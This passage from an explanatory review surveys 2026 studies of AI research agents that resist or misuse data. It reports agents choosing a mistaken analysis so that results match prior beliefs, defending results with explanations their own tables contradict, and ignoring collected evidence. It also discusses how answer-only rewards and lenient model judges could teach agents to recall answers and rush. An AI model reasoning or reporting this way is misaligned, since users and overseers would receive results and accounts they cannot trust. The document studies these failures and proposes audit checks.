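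The first answer is the strongest, since an agent that discounts a result should still report it. But each agent also had to state on a form how well the data supported its answer. Only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that switched, so many of the agents had apparently noticed a problem and indicated it on the form. An agent that keeps the known answer and openly reports the conflict scores no credit on evidence-grounded accuracy, though this may be the best response to a suspicious file. The 41% therefore measures how often answers change with the data, and some of the other runs may have been reasonable.

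The test with coded gene names, which covered ten of the questions, helps explain why agents resisted reversed evidence. With the names hidden, the Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and the two GPT models' rates rose by similar amounts.

The agents could therefore do the analysis, but their knowledge of the genes had been competing with it. This explanation fits less well with another comparison, in which agents followed reversals in 62% of runs where they had known the answer without data and in 57% of the others. Prior knowledge should have made the first figure lower. The test with hidden names is better evidence because it compares the same questions. But hiding the names also removes any good reason to distrust the data, so the test can't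 show whether the agents were right to resist the data earlier.

### Changing the analysis until the answer fits

A person with strong prior beliefs can reasonably doubt a surprising result, but shouldn't switch to a worse method to get rid of it. To test whether AI agents do this, Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave them 20,000 synthetic health records and asked them to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were always the same, but Yang described the exposure as alcohol, an unnamed "X" or COVID-19 vaccination. In a separate test, all four agents had ranked alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

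In these records the exposure was harmful. An analysis that adjusted for patients' earlier characteristics showed that it multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.8 to 1.9. Also adjusting for follow-up visits and medication after the exposure was a mistake that hid some of the harm. Yang then built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless but the same mistake made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent's final answer relied on the mistaken analysis.

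| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM and Gemini made the mistake more often for the vaccine when it hid harm, and more often for alcohol when it made harm appear. An honest belief that follow-up visits matter more for vaccines would have produced the same difference in both datasets. Opus showed a clear pattern only in the first dataset. It also ran more commands when the correct analysis gave an unwelcome result, an average of 4.5 more for the vaccine and 1.1 more for alcohol.

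Clearer instructions reduced the problem. GLM found alcohol harmful in every run, but it found the vaccine harmful in 12% of runs at first and in 46% after Yang specified which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure.

GPT-5.6 Sol never made the mistake, and Yang's reading of its traces suggests that it often applied one fixed rule whatever the result. But the same model kept many of its old answers in Zhang and Li's test. A fixed method may keep an agent from choosing a convenient analysis, but the agent may still trust a remembered fact over the result.

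Yang's labels might change more than an agent's beliefs, since "vaccine" and "alcohol" also suggest different research methods. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) addresses this by assigning the beliefs directly. Agents given opposing personas reported different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data in politics, public health, psychology and biology.

### Results that agents collect and never use

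Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied the steps AI agents take to get from data to an answer. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a liquid by adding chemicals and watching what happened.

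The researchers then examined a sample of traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and marked which steps referred to which. If no later step referred to a piece of evidence, it counted as not taken up. People checked 25 traces and agreed with the model's labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

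In 68% of traces, the agent collected evidence but did not use it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised a belief after evidence had refuted it. It used several independent tests to evaluate one hypothesis in only 7% of traces.

These percentages count traces in which a pattern appears, so the 68% doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. Unused evidence isn't always anomalous, since a result may be redundant or confirm what the agent expected. The 26% is hard to judge without knowing how many traces contained a refutation that called for a change of mind. Agents left evidence unused more often in the procedural tasks (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). An agent following a procedure has few beliefs to defend, so much of this neglect looks more like inattention than resistance to anomalies.

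The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have overtaken, so the rates may be lower today. But Zhang and Li found that recent models can still notice a change in the data without changing their answer.

### Explanations that the agent's own figures refute

In June 2026, a small particle physics study found agents that contradicted results they had already reported. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to tell muons from electrons using the times at which their light reaches a detector buried in ice. The agents could run a simulation at several distances. The share of light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first photon separates the two particles well, and it is higher for muons.

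Eulig classified 28 attempts, 20 by Claude Opus 4.6 and eight by two Gemini 2.5 models. In four of the Claude attempts and three of the Gemini attempts, the agent reached a result that held up where the agent had tested it, but defended the result with an explanation that its own data contradicted.

In some attempts, Eulig also planted a false claim in the instructions, that electrons produce the larger share of early light. All five Claude agents in this condition rejected it after looking at the data, but one of them apparently didn't check its own claims as carefully. It chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, saying that a muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at the closest distance was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the early-light measure as unreliable, although the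 same table showed a larger share of early light for muons at all three distances.

A Gemini agent also favoured the spread of arrival times. It noticed that its rule failed at the largest distance, attributed the reversal to "increased photon scattering" and still called the measure robust. This is close to what Chinn and Brewer call reinterpreting the data. When Eulig combined many runs, the reversal disappeared, so the anomaly had been a chance fluctuation. The agent was right not to abandon the rule over this anomaly, but its explanation was unsupported.

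Eulig proposes using each explanation to make a prediction about a distance that the agent did not use to justify it, then checking the prediction in the simulation. This catches four of the seven cases. The other three involve a badly defined version of the early-light measure, and recalculating the correct version on the same data catches them. Eulig coded the attempts alone and designed both checks afterward, so catching all seven cases is little evidence of how well the checks would work on new ones. The study shows that the failure occurs, but it is too small to show how common it is.

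### When agents trust new data too much

In some settings, agents don't resist new data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose batches of experiments for goals such as finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. After each batch, they estimated the model's beliefs from its written reasoning and the experiments it chose next.

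The researchers checked whether the models' beliefs changed the way a rational agent's would. A rational agent can't predict which way its next update will go. If its confidence in one ingredient regularly falls from 60% to 40% after the next batch, its confidence should have been 40% already. In the experiments, high beliefs tended to fall and low beliefs tended to rise, which means the models were overreacting. The first batch moved their beliefs about three times as much as later ones did. This happened in every model, whether or not the researchers hid the chemical names.

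These results may differ so much from Zhang and Li's because the models did not seem to know the best combinations in advance, whereas the models in Zhang and Li's study already knew most of the answers. Although the models overreacted, they did not look widely for exceptions. They kept choosing experiments similar to those they had already seen, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst) that worked best. An agent can miss a true exception because it never runs the experiment that would reveal it.

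The opposite error is accepting a false result. *InquiTree* (2026) tests for this by occasionally giving agents plausible but fake findings. The agents repeated a study far more often after a fake result than after a genuine one, so they could partly tell the two apart. *InquiTree* also suggests that a longer record of earlier findings can make agents worse at spotting fakes, by encouraging them to value a coherent story over caution.

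### Making agents record what changed their minds

A written record can't stop an agent from misjudging an anomaly, but it can stop the anomaly from vanishing. In July 2026, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, introduced a protocol that makes an agent keep such a record while it works:

1. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction that it can test and an initial probability.
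2. After a test, it attaches the result, says whether the result supports or contradicts the hypothesis, and gives a new probability with its reasons.
3. If it doesn't trust a computed result, the result stays on record but the probability can't change.
4. It may mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can shelve one that it can't test further as "dormant", with a reason.

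Nobody can overwrite or delete an entry. The third rule therefore lets an agent discount a result without erasing it.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atoms favours. In one case, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a revised explanation at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18. An ordinary planning agent with the same underlying model, GPT-5.5, spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison covers only three runs of each agent, and part of the difference arises because the protocol requires the agent to write down its beliefs.

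No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was ever overturned. Many of these hypotheses combined or refined earlier ones that already had evidence, so their high starting values may have been justified. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may instead have failed to test them severely enough. Planting false hypotheses that the agent finds very plausible would help to settle which explanation is right.

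The record also depends on what the agent puts in it. In one run, an agent using an older model, GPT-4.1, did calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. The agent decides which results to trust, so it could dismiss every result that contradicts what it expects. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest using automatic checks or an independent auditor, which could work from the existing record.

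Their protocol organises evidence around hypotheses, so there is no obvious place to record a strange result that bears on none of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a separate register of anomalies, which would link each unexplained observation to the models it challenges. The paper also proposes requiring agents to state a scientific reason before they delete an outlier. *EvoSCM* (2026) goes further, with an agent that writes its hypotheses as explicit causal models and works out which part of a model to correct when a prediction fails. This agent gave more accurate explanations and predictions than the agents it was compared with.

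### Priors, weak analysis or the reward?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (May 2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argued that an agent pursuing a single fixed reward is likely to discard anomalous results. Scientists often change their goals when they learn something unexpected, which a fixed reward doesn't allow for. Suppose an agent searches for battery materials and earns its reward when simulation and experiment agree. If one material performs much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, the agent might drop it, whereas a scientist would use the mismatch to improve the simulation.

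Comparing a simulation with an experiment normally tests the simulation against reality. But if the agent can choose which materials to count, the comparison creates coherence pressure to exclude those that disagree. For example, if the simulation and the experiment agree on nine of ten materials, excluding the tenth raises agreement from 90% to 100% without improving the simulation.

Bisht and colleagues argue this but did not test it. Their evidence that agents fail to revise their beliefs comes from the trace study by Ríos-García and colleagues, and the two papers have two authors in common. None of the experiments on research agents varied a reward for consistency, and there are three other possible explanations.

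Strong prior knowledge is the best-supported explanation for the agents' behaviour, because hiding the gene names changed that behaviour while the evidence stayed the same. Yang's results show that prior beliefs can also affect which analysis an agent chooses.

Weak analysis explains less of the resistance, since agents handled the same data well when the names were hidden. It matters more when agents have little prior knowledge. Zhang and Li also tried four synthetic genetics problems, on which even Opus 5.5 was right only 42% of the time. When the researchers reversed the data, the Claude models' answers changed in the right way 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). In one problem, Opus estimated an effect of 1.87 and then −1.87, when the true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Its estimate reversed with the data, but both answers were too inaccurate to pass.

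Agents may also have learned to give an answer regardless of the data. The Claude agents typically took 30 seconds on the original data and 38 seconds on the reversed data, although they were allowed 40 minutes. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the agents chose it in 57% of runs when the evidence was removed and never with the original data. Much of the agents' failure to act on missing evidence therefore came from being forced to choose an answer. The option made much less difference when the evidence was reversed, as expected, because those data do support an answer.

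If developers used scores that compare only the final answer with a key as training rewards, they could encourage agents to recall answers and to rush, because a remembered answer scores as well as a derived one and takes less work. Having a model judge the whole analysis doesn't necessarily help. When Zhang and Li gave such a judge the original key, it usually scored runs that ignored reversed evidence higher than runs that followed it. They mostly corrected this by telling the judge that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer and that matching the key was not enough.

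Researchers could also use the edited datasets to test how rewarding consistency affects a model. They could compare a copy trained for agreement with a copy that lacked this training, both with the gene names visible and with them hidden. If the trained copy followed fewer reversals only when it could see the names, the training would probably have strengthened its prior beliefs. If it also followed fewer with the names hidden, the training would have made it less responsive to data in general.
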